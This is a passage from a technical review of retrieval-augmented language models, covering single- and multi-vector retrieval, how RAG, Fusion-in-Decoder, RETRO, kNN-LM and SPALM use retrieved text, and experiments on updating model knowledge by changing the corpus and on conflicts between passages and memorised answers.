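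*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves that single vectors may need exponentially many dimensions to approximate the numerical scores that multi-vector retrieval gives passages. However, a retriever only has to put passages in the right order. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) showed that fairly small single vectors can reproduce the order in the first paper's example. They then built another example in which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions even to reproduce the order, while a multi-vector representation of moderate size suffices. Its queries combine conditions that a passage can each satisfy in several ways, like a request for a jacket that is red or blue and made of wool or cotton.

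This is consistent with the bound of 2k + 1 dimensions, because each query in the construction has an exponentially large number of relevant passages. The result is therefore little evidence about questions that a handful of passages can answer. On ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with the same kind of query, Agarwal and colleagues found that multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector models even after fine-tuning. The gap persisted in a model that had learned both representations together, so differences in training probably don't explain it.

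The extra vectors make searches slower and the index tens of times larger, according to *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish multi-vector model. *LEMUR* (2026) reduces the slowdown by converting multi-vector search into single-vector search, which is about ten times faster than earlier multi-vector methods. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) obtain multi-vector retrievers from existing single-vector models, with little or no further training, by using internal vectors that those models normally discard. The usual compromise is still to fetch candidates with a single-vector retriever and re-rank them with a multi-vector model. Re-ranking cannot recover a passage that the first search missed, and in the tests of Wikum and colleagues, single-vector retrievers still fell short of their ceiling when they returned 100 passages.

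## How does the language model use what was retrieved?

Retrieved passages can enter a language model at its input, in its middle layers or at its output. The choice affects whether the model can combine facts from several passages, how much computation each passage requires, and how much of the network needs training.

The models in this section are transformers with one of two layouts. In an encoder–decoder, such as T5 or BART, the encoder turns the input into vectors, one per token. The decoder then writes the output token by token. At each step it attends to the encoder's vectors, which is called cross-attention. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, has no encoder and continues the text it is given.

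### Averaging over passages

RAG, the system that Lewis and colleagues built, gives the passages to its reader one at a time. It joins the question to a passage, passes both to BART, and repeats this for each retrieved passage. It then has to merge the results into one prediction, which Lewis and colleagues did in two ways. Let y₁, …, y_N be the tokens of the output, and let y_<i be the tokens before y_i. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole output:

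p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

RAG-Token takes a new average at every token:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

Suppose two passages each have a retrieval probability of 0.5, and the correct answer has two tokens. The reader gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the first passage, and 0.1 and 0.8 with the second, so each passage supports one of the two tokens.

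RAG-Sequence: 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.08

RAG-Token: (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025

The difference comes from the passage weights at the second token. In RAG-Sequence, a passage that predicted the first token well in effect gains weight for the rest of the output. By Bayes' rule, the first passage's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.89, even though the second passage would be more useful at this point. RAG-Token resets the weight to 0.5 for every token. Resetting helps when an answer draws on several passages, but it also makes it easier to join the beginning of one answer to the end of another.

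RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token scored almost the same on Natural Questions, with 44.5 and 44.1 exact match. RAG-Token did better at writing clues for the American quiz show Jeopardy!, which often contain two separate facts. It scored 22.6, against 21.5 for RAG-Sequence, on a measure of word overlap with real clues that gives extra weight to names. For the input "Hemingway", RAG-Token wrote a clue that mentions two novels, *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. Lewis and colleagues calculated how much each passage contributed to each token. One passage contributed most when the model wrote "Sun", and another when it wrote "A Farewell to Arms".

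After the first token of each title, the contributions evened out, apparently because BART could finish the titles from its own parameters. BART completed one title without any passage when given the opening "The Sun". A passage can therefore prompt the reader to produce something already stored in its parameters. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, RAG still answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. A reader that can only copy from passages, like the one in DrQA, would have scored zero on these questions.

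Retrieving more passages at test time steadily improved RAG-Sequence on Natural Questions, while RAG-Token performed best with ten. RAG-Token assigns a probability to each next token, so it can generate text with standard decoding methods. RAG-Sequence has to generate candidate answers for each passage separately, then score each candidate with the passages that did not produce it. This is slow for long outputs, so a faster variant skips the second step and treats the missing scores as zero.

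In both versions, the reader never processes two passages together. Suppose the question is where a novel's author was born, and one passage names the author while another gives the author's birthplace. Neither passage alone makes the answer likely, and the average of two low probabilities is still low. REALM has the same limitation.

### Reading the passages together

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, removed this limitation with a design called Fusion-in-Decoder. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The system then joins all the resulting vectors into one long sequence, and the decoder attends to the whole sequence as it writes the answer:

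answer = Decoder( [ Encoder(q, z₁); Encoder(q, z₂); …; Encoder(q, z_n) ] )

The decoder can thus take the author's name from one passage and the birthplace from another.

Encoding the passages separately saves computation. In the encoder's self-attention, every token attends to every token of the same text, so the number of comparisons is the square of the text's length in tokens. Joining twenty 200-token passages into one text of 4,000 tokens requires 4,000², or 16 million, comparisons. Encoding them separately requires 20 × 200², or 800,000, a twentieth as many. In general, encoding n passages of equal length separately divides the number of comparisons by n. This saving applies only to the encoder's self-attention. The feed-forward layers process each token individually, so they require the same computation either way, and the decoder still attends to all 4,000 vectors for every token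 it writes.

Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Their T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters scored 48.2 and 51.4 exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5 for RAG, which used a 400-million-parameter BART. The systems also used different pre-trained models and numbers of passages, so reading the passages together may not explain the whole gain. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 improved results by 3.5 per cent on Natural Questions and 6 per cent on TriviaQA. Most systems that copy their answer from a passage perform best with around 10 to 20 passages.

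The reader has to be trained to handle many passages. When Izacard and Grave trained it with 5 passages and tested it with 100, it scored 37.8 on development questions from Natural Questions, compared with 46.5 when they trained it with 100. Another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages raised the 37.8 to 45.0. Training first with fewer passages and then briefly with 100 let them reach 46.0 in 147 hours of GPU time instead of 425.

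Unlike RAG's formulas, Fusion-in-Decoder's formula contains no retrieval probability p(z|x). The probability the retriever assigns to a retrieved passage therefore has no effect on the answer. The order of the passages has no effect either, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out. Because the formula leaves out the retrieval probability, the reader's ordinary prediction loss gives the retriever no training signal. Izacard and Grave used existing retrievers, DPR and BM25, and left them unchanged. Atlas has a Fusion-in-Decoder reader, so it needs separate objectives, such as perplexity distillation, to train its retriever.

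One remaining weakness is that the encoder cannot relate one passage to another. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) lets passages exchange information inside the encoder through a shared set of vectors. The model beat the best earlier result on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the parameters. Part of that reduction in parameters comes from removing the decoder.

Another weakness is that the encoder has to process every passage again for each new question, because the question is part of its input. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a model whose decoder reads 20 chunks of text that the encoder has processed in advance. The model selects these chunks itself, using its attention mechanism. To teach it to do this, the developers trained only 64 additional token vectors, with about 164,000 parameters, and 272 weights for combining attention scores.

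### Retrieving again as the text goes on

RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder retrieve once, using the question. That suits short answers, but a long text may need different passages at the end than at the beginning. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduces RETRO, which retrieves again after every 64 tokens.

RETRO divides a text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of BERT produces an embedding for each chunk, and the system searches its database for the chunks with the closest embeddings, called neighbours. The model receives each neighbour along with its continuation, the 64 tokens that follow it in its source document, for a total of 128 tokens per neighbour. RETRO includes the continuation because, as Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) explain in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented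 Language Models Training Efficiency*, if a neighbour resembles the chunk the model has just written, the neighbour's continuation will probably resemble the chunk the model has to write next.

RETRO ignores neighbours from the same document as the training text, just as REALM excludes the source passage during training. Because BERT stays frozen, RETRO can find the neighbours of all the training chunks before training begins.

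A small encoder turns the neighbours into vectors. It also attends to the chunk that retrieved them, so the same neighbour can get different vectors in different contexts. The main network is a decoder-only language model with an additional cross-attention step in every third layer, starting with the sixth. If h is the network's vector at some position in the text, and the rows of the matrix E are the vectors of the neighbours' tokens, this step computes

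CA(h, E) = softmax(E K Qᵀ h)ᵀ · E V

where K, Q and V are matrices that the network learns. The softmax gives each neighbour token a weight according to how well it matches h. The weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors then goes into the network's vector at that position.

The difficulty is to keep the prediction left to right. A language model must predict each token using only the tokens before it, but a chunk's neighbours depend on all 64 of its tokens. If the neighbours influenced the prediction of the tenth token, they could reveal information about the next 54. RETRO therefore uses the neighbours of one chunk only to predict the next. For a token x_t in chunk C_u, the model computes

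p( x_t | x_<t, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(C_u₋₁) )

where Ret(C) stands for the neighbours of chunk C. The first chunk gets no help from retrieval.

In a decoder, the vector at position t predicts the token at position t + 1. The first chunk contains tokens 1 to 64, so its neighbours enter at positions 64 to 127, which predict tokens 65 to 128. Position 64 can use them because the chunk is complete at that point. This arrangement is called chunked cross-attention. Each position attends directly to the neighbours of only one chunk, so the computation grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text. Information from earlier neighbours can still reach later positions through ordinary self-attention.

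Developers can add RETRO's neighbour encoder and cross-attention to an existing language model. Borgeaud and colleagues froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only these added parts, which made up less than 10 per cent of the weights. This took 3 per cent as many training sequences as the original pre-training, and the result was almost as good as a RETRO model trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, such a model works exactly as it did before.

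RETRO does less well at answering questions. Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7.5 billion parameters on Natural Questions, using 20 passages from DPR for each question. They had to pad the input so the first chunk ended just before the answer, because the passages cannot affect anything earlier. The model scored 45.5, while Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4 with about a tenth of the parameters. Using more than 20 passages did not help. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the encoder–decoder design and pre-training of T5, which Fusion-in-Decoder is built on, make it rely more on its encoder's output.

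Another question is how far RETRO understands its neighbours and how far it copies from them. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute its gains to both copying and more general use of the retrieved text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann added RETRO's components to a GPT model with 345 million parameters and trained ten versions of it, each with a different limit on the number of tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk used to retrieve it. None of the versions had a limit at test time.

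Perplexity hardly changed until the limit on shared tokens reached about 32, then fell sharply. Models trained with lower limits also answered fewer questions correctly on Natural Questions. Training on neighbours with little literal overlap had evidently not taught them to use retrieval, even when better neighbours were available.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then added artificial overlap by replacing some of the retrieved text with another language model's paraphrase of the input chunk. The model then approached its lowest perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000. These experiments used a small model, but they suggest that RETRO first learns to use retrieval from passages that nearly repeat its own text. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists RETRO++ and InstructRetro as later models of this type. InstructRetro adds training on instructions.

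### Mixing two predictions

kNN-LM leaves the language model unchanged and adds retrieval only at the output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built it by storing the same pairs of context vector and next token as a cache model, but from a large collection of text instead of the text being predicted. For each new token, the system finds the k stored vectors nearest to f(x), the vector of the current context x, with k = 1,024 in their experiments. It turns them into a probability distribution:

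p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ_i 1[v_i = y] · exp( −d(k_i, f(x)) )

Here k_i is a stored vector, v_i is the token that followed it, and d is the squared distance between two vectors. The factor 1[v_i = y] is 1 if the stored token is y and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the weights of all neighbours that were followed by y. The system mixes this distribution with the language model's own, as in the cache models of Grave and colleagues:

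p(y|x) = λ · p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y|x)

Suppose the text so far is "Dickens wrote" and the search returns three contexts at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. The first and third were followed by "Oliver" and the second by "Great". Their weights are exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.050, which add up to 0.553. The neighbours therefore give "Oliver" a probability of (0.368 + 0.050) / 0.553 ≈ 0.76. If the language model gives it 0.20 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is

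0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.34

If the language model also gives "David" a probability of 0.20, the final probability of "David" is only 0.15, because none of the neighbours was followed by that word.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens of training text, the language model alone had a perplexity of 18.65. kNN-LM reduced this to 16.12, and adding a continuous cache of recent words lowered it to 15.79, the best result at the time. The cache alone reached only 18.27. The stored text was the model's own training text, so retrieval added no new information. The gain was greater with a larger store. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, which fell to 13.73 with a store of 3 billion tokens. A model trained on all 3 billion tokens, without retrieval, reached 15.17.

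kNN-LM's drawback is that it stores a vector for every token in the text it retrieves from and runs a search for every token it predicts. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that the vectors for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens take up 15 terabytes, whereas RETRO's index for the same text takes up 215 gigabytes. In their comparison on WikiText-103, with both methods retrieving from Wikipedia, RETRO had a slightly lower perplexity (18.97 against 19.54).

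kNN-LM also uses the same λ for every token, although retrieval may help with a surname and be useless for the word "of". Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong (2021), in *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models*, replaced λ with a gate that the model learns. Their model, SPALM, retrieves the tokens that followed similar contexts, usually four of them, and looks up their embeddings y₁, …, y₄. It combines these into one memory vector m, with more weight on the embeddings that best match the network's current vector h:

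m = Σ_k a_k · y_k, where a_k = exp(y_k · h) / Σ_j exp(y_j · h)

The gate g then determines how much of the network's vector and how much of the memory vector to use:

g = σ(w · h)

z = g · h + (1 − g) · m

The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and w is a vector of parameters that the model learns. SPALM computes the probabilities of the next token from z. When g is close to 1, the memory has little effect on them. SPALM mixes vectors instead of probabilities, so in principle the memory could also hold something other than words, such as images.

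Yogatama and colleagues compared SPALM with kNN-LM and with Transformer-XL, the network they used as the base for both. The first two rows below give perplexities. The third gives bits per character, a related measure for models that predict text one character at a time. Lower is better for both measures.

| Test set | Transformer-XL | kNN-LM | SPALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
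| News articles (WMT) | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia by character (enwik8) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The gate gave no advantage on WikiText-103. On the news articles, kNN-LM and SPALM were almost level on development texts from November (13.1 and 13.0), but kNN-LM fell behind on test texts from December, apparently because its λ, which had been the best choice for November, suited December less well. When predicting characters, a fixed λ made results worse, while SPALM learned to keep its gate close to 1 most of the time. However, SPALM has to find neighbours for every training token, which took 18 hours on 9,000 processors for the news articles.

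### Why does kNN-LM lower perplexity?

A model can benefit from looking up text it has already trained on, which is puzzling. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that rare patterns, such as names and facts, are easier to store for lookup than to learn in the parameters. Later experiments only partly support this explanation.

In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) used kNN-LM to lower a model's perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1. They then replaced kNN-LM's store with a trained table about 5,000 times smaller, which contained one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Mixing the table's predictions with the model's own gave a perplexity of 20.35, so they got a little over half of the original improvement without retrieving anything.

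Combining two predictions helps even when neither involves a search, apparently because the predictions use different vectors. A language model normally predicts from the output of its final layer, but kNN-LM uses a vector from an earlier point in that layer. Each vector contains information that is harder to use in the other.

Approximate search also worked better than exact search. Perplexity was 19.17 with approximate search and 19.74 with the true nearest neighbours and exact distances. Xu and colleagues suggest that the imprecision keeps the system from relying too heavily on accidental details of the training text. Adjusting the softmax temperature removed part of the difference.

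Xu and colleagues tested several other explanations without success. For example, mixing in a second network that had memorised the training text did not help, so memorisation alone is not enough. But the store does contribute something, because perplexity fell steadily as they increased its size from 5 to 100 per cent of the training text. They used a store made from the model's own training text, so their findings are weaker evidence about a store that contains new information.

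Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested the claim about rare words using GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more rare tokens. kNN-LM reduced perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, a smaller improvement than on the original test text (14.37 to 10.74). For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the language model did. For more frequent tokens, the neighbours' average probability was similar to the language model's or higher.

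In most cases, a rare token was missing from the retrieved neighbours. The stored contexts of rare tokens lie far apart and are mixed with those of other tokens, and compressing the vectors to save space distorts them more. Rare words as a group do not account for the improvement, though predictions of individual names may still improve greatly, as in the examples Khandelwal and colleagues examined.

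### Lower perplexity without better text or reasoning

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested whether retrieval helps a model write its own text rather than predict existing text. GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, received the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts and wrote the next 150. Retrieval had reduced the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but automatic measures of the generated text showed no consistent improvement. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51 per cent of the time.

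One reason is that kNN-LM lowered the probability of the correct next token in 58 per cent of cases and raised it in the other 42. Perplexity can still improve, because the formula limits the losses but not the gains. With λ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability. But if the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.8, its final probability is about 0.2, or 200 times the model's. On the logarithmic scale that perplexity uses, this gain offsets 18 of the largest possible losses. When the model generates text, however, slightly worse predictions at most positions can cancel out the benefit of a few much better ones.

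The search also became less reliable as the text grew longer. The neighbours' distribution spread over more tokens, and did so faster than the language model's own, probably because the system was searching with text it had generated, which resembled the stored human writing less and less. However, GPT-2 small often writes poorly with or without retrieval, which makes differences hard to detect.

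In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) used stronger models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters). They built one store of 610 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store reduced perplexity on text of its own kind and increased it on the other kind. With the first store, Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.63 to 9.74.

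On simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the stores often improved results slightly. On tasks that require reasoning, they usually made no difference or made results worse. Without retrieval, Llama 2 solved 14.8 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. It solved 13.5 per cent with the mathematics store and 12.1 per cent with the general one.

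A poor search could explain such results, so Geng and colleagues also tested an ideal case in which the neighbours always included the correct answer. The table shows Llama 3's scores. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | No retrieval | General store | Correct answer always among the neighbours |
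|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |

Better search would therefore help a lot, but even in the ideal case the model scored below 50 on the two tests where it had to write the answer. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The search returned names of actors from *Stargate SG-1*, which fit the sentence but meet only one of the question's two conditions.

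This problem is specific to models that mix predictions at the output. kNN-LM uses only the words that followed similar contexts and how close those contexts were, so its network never processes the retrieved text. Fusion-in-Decoder and RETRO process the text in their layers, where they can at least relate it to the question and to other passages.

### Putting passages in the prompt

The simplest method copies the retrieved passages into the prompt before the question, and the language model processes them like any other text. This works even with models whose weights are inaccessible, but the passages take up room in the prompt, and the computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the total length.

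The table compares the methods in their usual form.

| Method | What the system retrieves | Where it enters the model | What needs training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Passages, once per input | At the input, one passage at a time; the system then averages the output probabilities | Reader and query encoder |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Up to 100 passages, once per input | In the decoder, through cross-attention to all passages | Reader |
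| RETRO | Chunks of 64 tokens with their continuations, once every 64 tokens | In every third layer from the sixth, through chunked cross-attention | Neighbour encoder and cross-attention; the rest of the network can stay frozen |
| kNN-LM | Tokens that followed similar contexts, at every token | At the output, by mixing probabilities | Nothing beyond the original language model; developers only choose λ |
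| SPALM | Tokens that followed similar contexts, at every token | Just before the output, by mixing vectors | Language model and gate |
| Passages in the prompt | Passages, usually once per input | At the input, all passages together | Nothing, although fine-tuning is possible |

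## Can the model's knowledge be changed by changing the corpus?

The claim that retrieval-augmented models are easy to update means that replacing or extending the corpus should change the model's answers to match the new text, without changing any trained parameters. The system only has to embed the new passages.

Updating the corpus changes the model's answer only if the retriever finds the new passage and the reader uses it. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro in January 2026. Suppose a corpus contains an updated article on Bulgaria's currency and an old travel guide that still mentions the lev, and the retriever gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the reader gives "euro" a probability of 0.9 with the article and 0.05 with the guide, the average weighted by retrieval probability is 0.73. But if the lev is so firmly stored in the reader's parameters that "euro" gets only 0.4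 even with the article, the average falls to 0.33.

Operators may want to change the corpus to add facts newer than the model, adapt the model to a new subject area, or remove text. The evidence differs for each purpose.

### New facts

Lewis and colleagues tested RAG with two copies of Wikipedia, from December 2016 and December 2018. They chose 82 political offices that had changed hands between those dates and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" RAG correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the dates didn't match, it named only 12 per cent of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy and 4 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy. The 12 per cent may come partly from the passages, since articles about an office often name its previous holder. With 82 questions, the higher scores have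 a margin of error of about ten points, but the effect is much larger.

Atlas's developers ran a larger test that also included T5, a closed-book model. They used TempLAMA, a set of fill-in questions whose answers change over time, and kept those with different answers in 2017 and 2020. For example, the footballer Theo Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned both models, each with 11 billion parameters, on 248 questions and tested them on 806 others. The table gives their exact-match scores.

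| Answers used in fine-tuning | Index at test time | Atlas, 2017 answers | Atlas, 2020 answers | T5, 2017 answers | T5, 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

After fine-tuning on 2017 answers, Atlas scored 53.1 on the 2020 answers once its index was updated, with no further training. That is about seven-eighths of the 60.5 it would have scored if also fine-tuned on 2020 answers. Swapping in an older index to recover earlier answers worked almost as well. T5 has no index to swap, and it scored only 3.6 even after fine-tuning on 2020 answers, probably because its pre-training text predated 2020.

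With the 2020 index, Atlas fine-tuned on 2017 answers still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 3.5 per cent when it was fine-tuned on 2020 answers. Fine-tuning on 2017 answers apparently made it more likely to give the older answer, either from its parameters or from passages that mention both answers.

A newer corpus can also lower a model's score on a test. Atlas's developers fine-tuned it on Natural Questions with copies of Wikipedia from five dates:

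| Date of the Wikipedia copy | Exact match, 64 examples | Exact match, full training set |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
| December 2018 | 45.1 | 64.0 |
| August 2019 | 44.1 | 62.4 |
| December 2020 | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| December 2021 | 41.3 | 59.6 |

The best copy is the one closest to the time when people typed these questions into Google, and the reference answers date from that time too. For instance, the expected answer to a question about when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022. A model with an up-to-date corpus could answer correctly and be marked wrong. The developers fine-tuned Atlas separately with each copy, so these figures measure how well the corpus matches the test rather than the effect of swapping the corpus after training.

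### A new subject area

kNN-LM mixes a language model's predictions with the words that followed similar contexts in a datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues trained the language model on Wikipedia and tested it on books, where its perplexity on its own was 34.84. Adding a datastore of other books reduced this to 20.47 without further training. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the datastore closed about half of the gap on the logarithmic scale. The best weight for the datastore's predictions, λ, was 0.65, compared with 0.25 when the model was predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

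Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built a system around this kind of change so that they could use copyrighted and private text without training on it. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on public-domain text and permissively licensed code, and put restricted text only in a datastore. They compared it with Pythia, an open model of similar size trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes copyrighted books and web pages. The table gives perplexities on eight kinds of text, each with its own datastore, using the kNN-LM method.

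| Test text | SILO without a datastore | SILO with a datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

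On average, the datastore closed about 90 per cent of the gap to Pythia. This figure somewhat overstates the typical result, because large gains on news, emails and clinical notes offset much smaller ones elsewhere. Capping each kind of text at 100 per cent lowers the average to about 76 per cent. On books, the datastore closed only 28 per cent of the gap. Each datastore also came from the same source as its test text, so the system never had to identify the subject.

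Placing a retrieved block of text in the prompt was less effective and closed 27 per cent of the gap on average. Min and colleagues found these blocks with BM25 and did not train the language model to use them.

### What the retriever and reader still have to know

To see what held SILO back, Min and colleagues replaced parts of it with Pythia. Perplexity improved only slightly when Pythia computed the context vectors for the search, but much more when Pythia served as the language model. SILO's main weakness was therefore that its language model was unfamiliar with the subject, which the datastore only partly made up for.

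Skills are even harder to add by changing the corpus. For example, Geng and colleagues' mathematics datastore did not help Llama 2 solve school mathematics problems. A retrieved worked solution can help a model that is already able to apply it, but adding the solution to the corpus does not train the model to calculate.

The retriever's training also limits what a change to the corpus can do. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, by Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, tested retrievers on simple questions about facts in Wikidata, such as where Arve Furset was born. Embedding retrievers did much worse than word matching, and handled uncommon names well only if their training had included questions of the same pattern. So when an operator adds a correct article about a little-known person, the answers may stay the same because the retriever never returns the article. Adding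 a word-matching search such as BM25 is a natural remedy, since it matches the rare name directly.

### When a passage contradicts the reader's memory

Even when retrieval succeeds, the reader's parameters may hold a different answer. In 2020, REALM's developers found that updating the corpus changed one of the model's predictions but not another. REALM could not fill in the name in "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver" with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, before Wikipedia had a page on the company. With a copy from January 2020, its most probable completion was "Lawrence". But when asked for the prime minister of the United Kingdom, REALM predicted "Thatcher" with both copies, nearly 30 years after Margaret Thatcher had left office. The developers suspected the cause was how often her name appears in Wikipedia.

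Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured this systematically. They took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

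M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model keeps the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it switches to the substitute. If it keeps the original in 20 per cent of cases and switches in 50 per cent, M is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or about 29 per cent. The ratio excludes the remaining 30 per cent of cases, in which the model gives another answer.

Readers often gave a third answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. A T5 reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions rarely switched to the substitute in more than half of cases, although it kept the original answer in at most 20 per cent. A reader fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept the original in up to 75 per cent.

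Much of what the reader memorised came from fine-tuning. The reader trained on Natural Questions had a memorisation ratio of 29.5 per cent on its training questions, but only 1.5 per cent on development questions whose answers had not appeared in training. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent on training questions and other questions whose answers had appeared in training. Larger readers may therefore be harder to update by changing the corpus.

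Worse retrieval during training also made readers rely more on memory. Longpre and colleagues showed this by training readers on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often. REALM's cold-start problem is similar.

Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, so that memorising the original no longer worked. The memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. With unaltered passages, exact match rose from 32.9 to 40.0 on questions with unfamiliar answers but fell from 70.9 to 64.9 on the training questions. However, a reader trained to follow its passages will also follow false ones. When Longpre and colleagues made passages obviously absurd by replacing a number or date with a name, the reader trained without altered passages kept its first answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions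 like those in its training data.

These experiments used one passage at a time, but a real corpus may contain many passages about the same fact. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested Fusion-in-Decoder with many passages. Even when the answer was altered in every passage that contained it, the memorisation ratio was still 2 to 15 per cent. When only some of these passages were altered, the reader tended to give the original answer. An operator who updates one article but leaves older text elsewhere in the corpus creates the same mix of new and old answers.

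### How often do current models follow the passage?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a single sentence that contradicted the correct answer to a question, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. There were 450 questions in three versions of the test. In the first, the model received the sentence and the question together. In the second, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 questions, the prompt warned that the text might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in per cent.

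| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The first column is closest to ordinary retrieval, and it suggests that most of these models can be updated through the prompt almost every time. The second column matters for chatbots that answer from memory first and search later. Well-known facts were harder to override in that test. Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3 per cent of the least-known subjects and 71.7 per cent of the best-known. DeepSeek's low score there overstates how often it kept its first answer, because in about a quarter of cases it gave neither that answer nor the false one.

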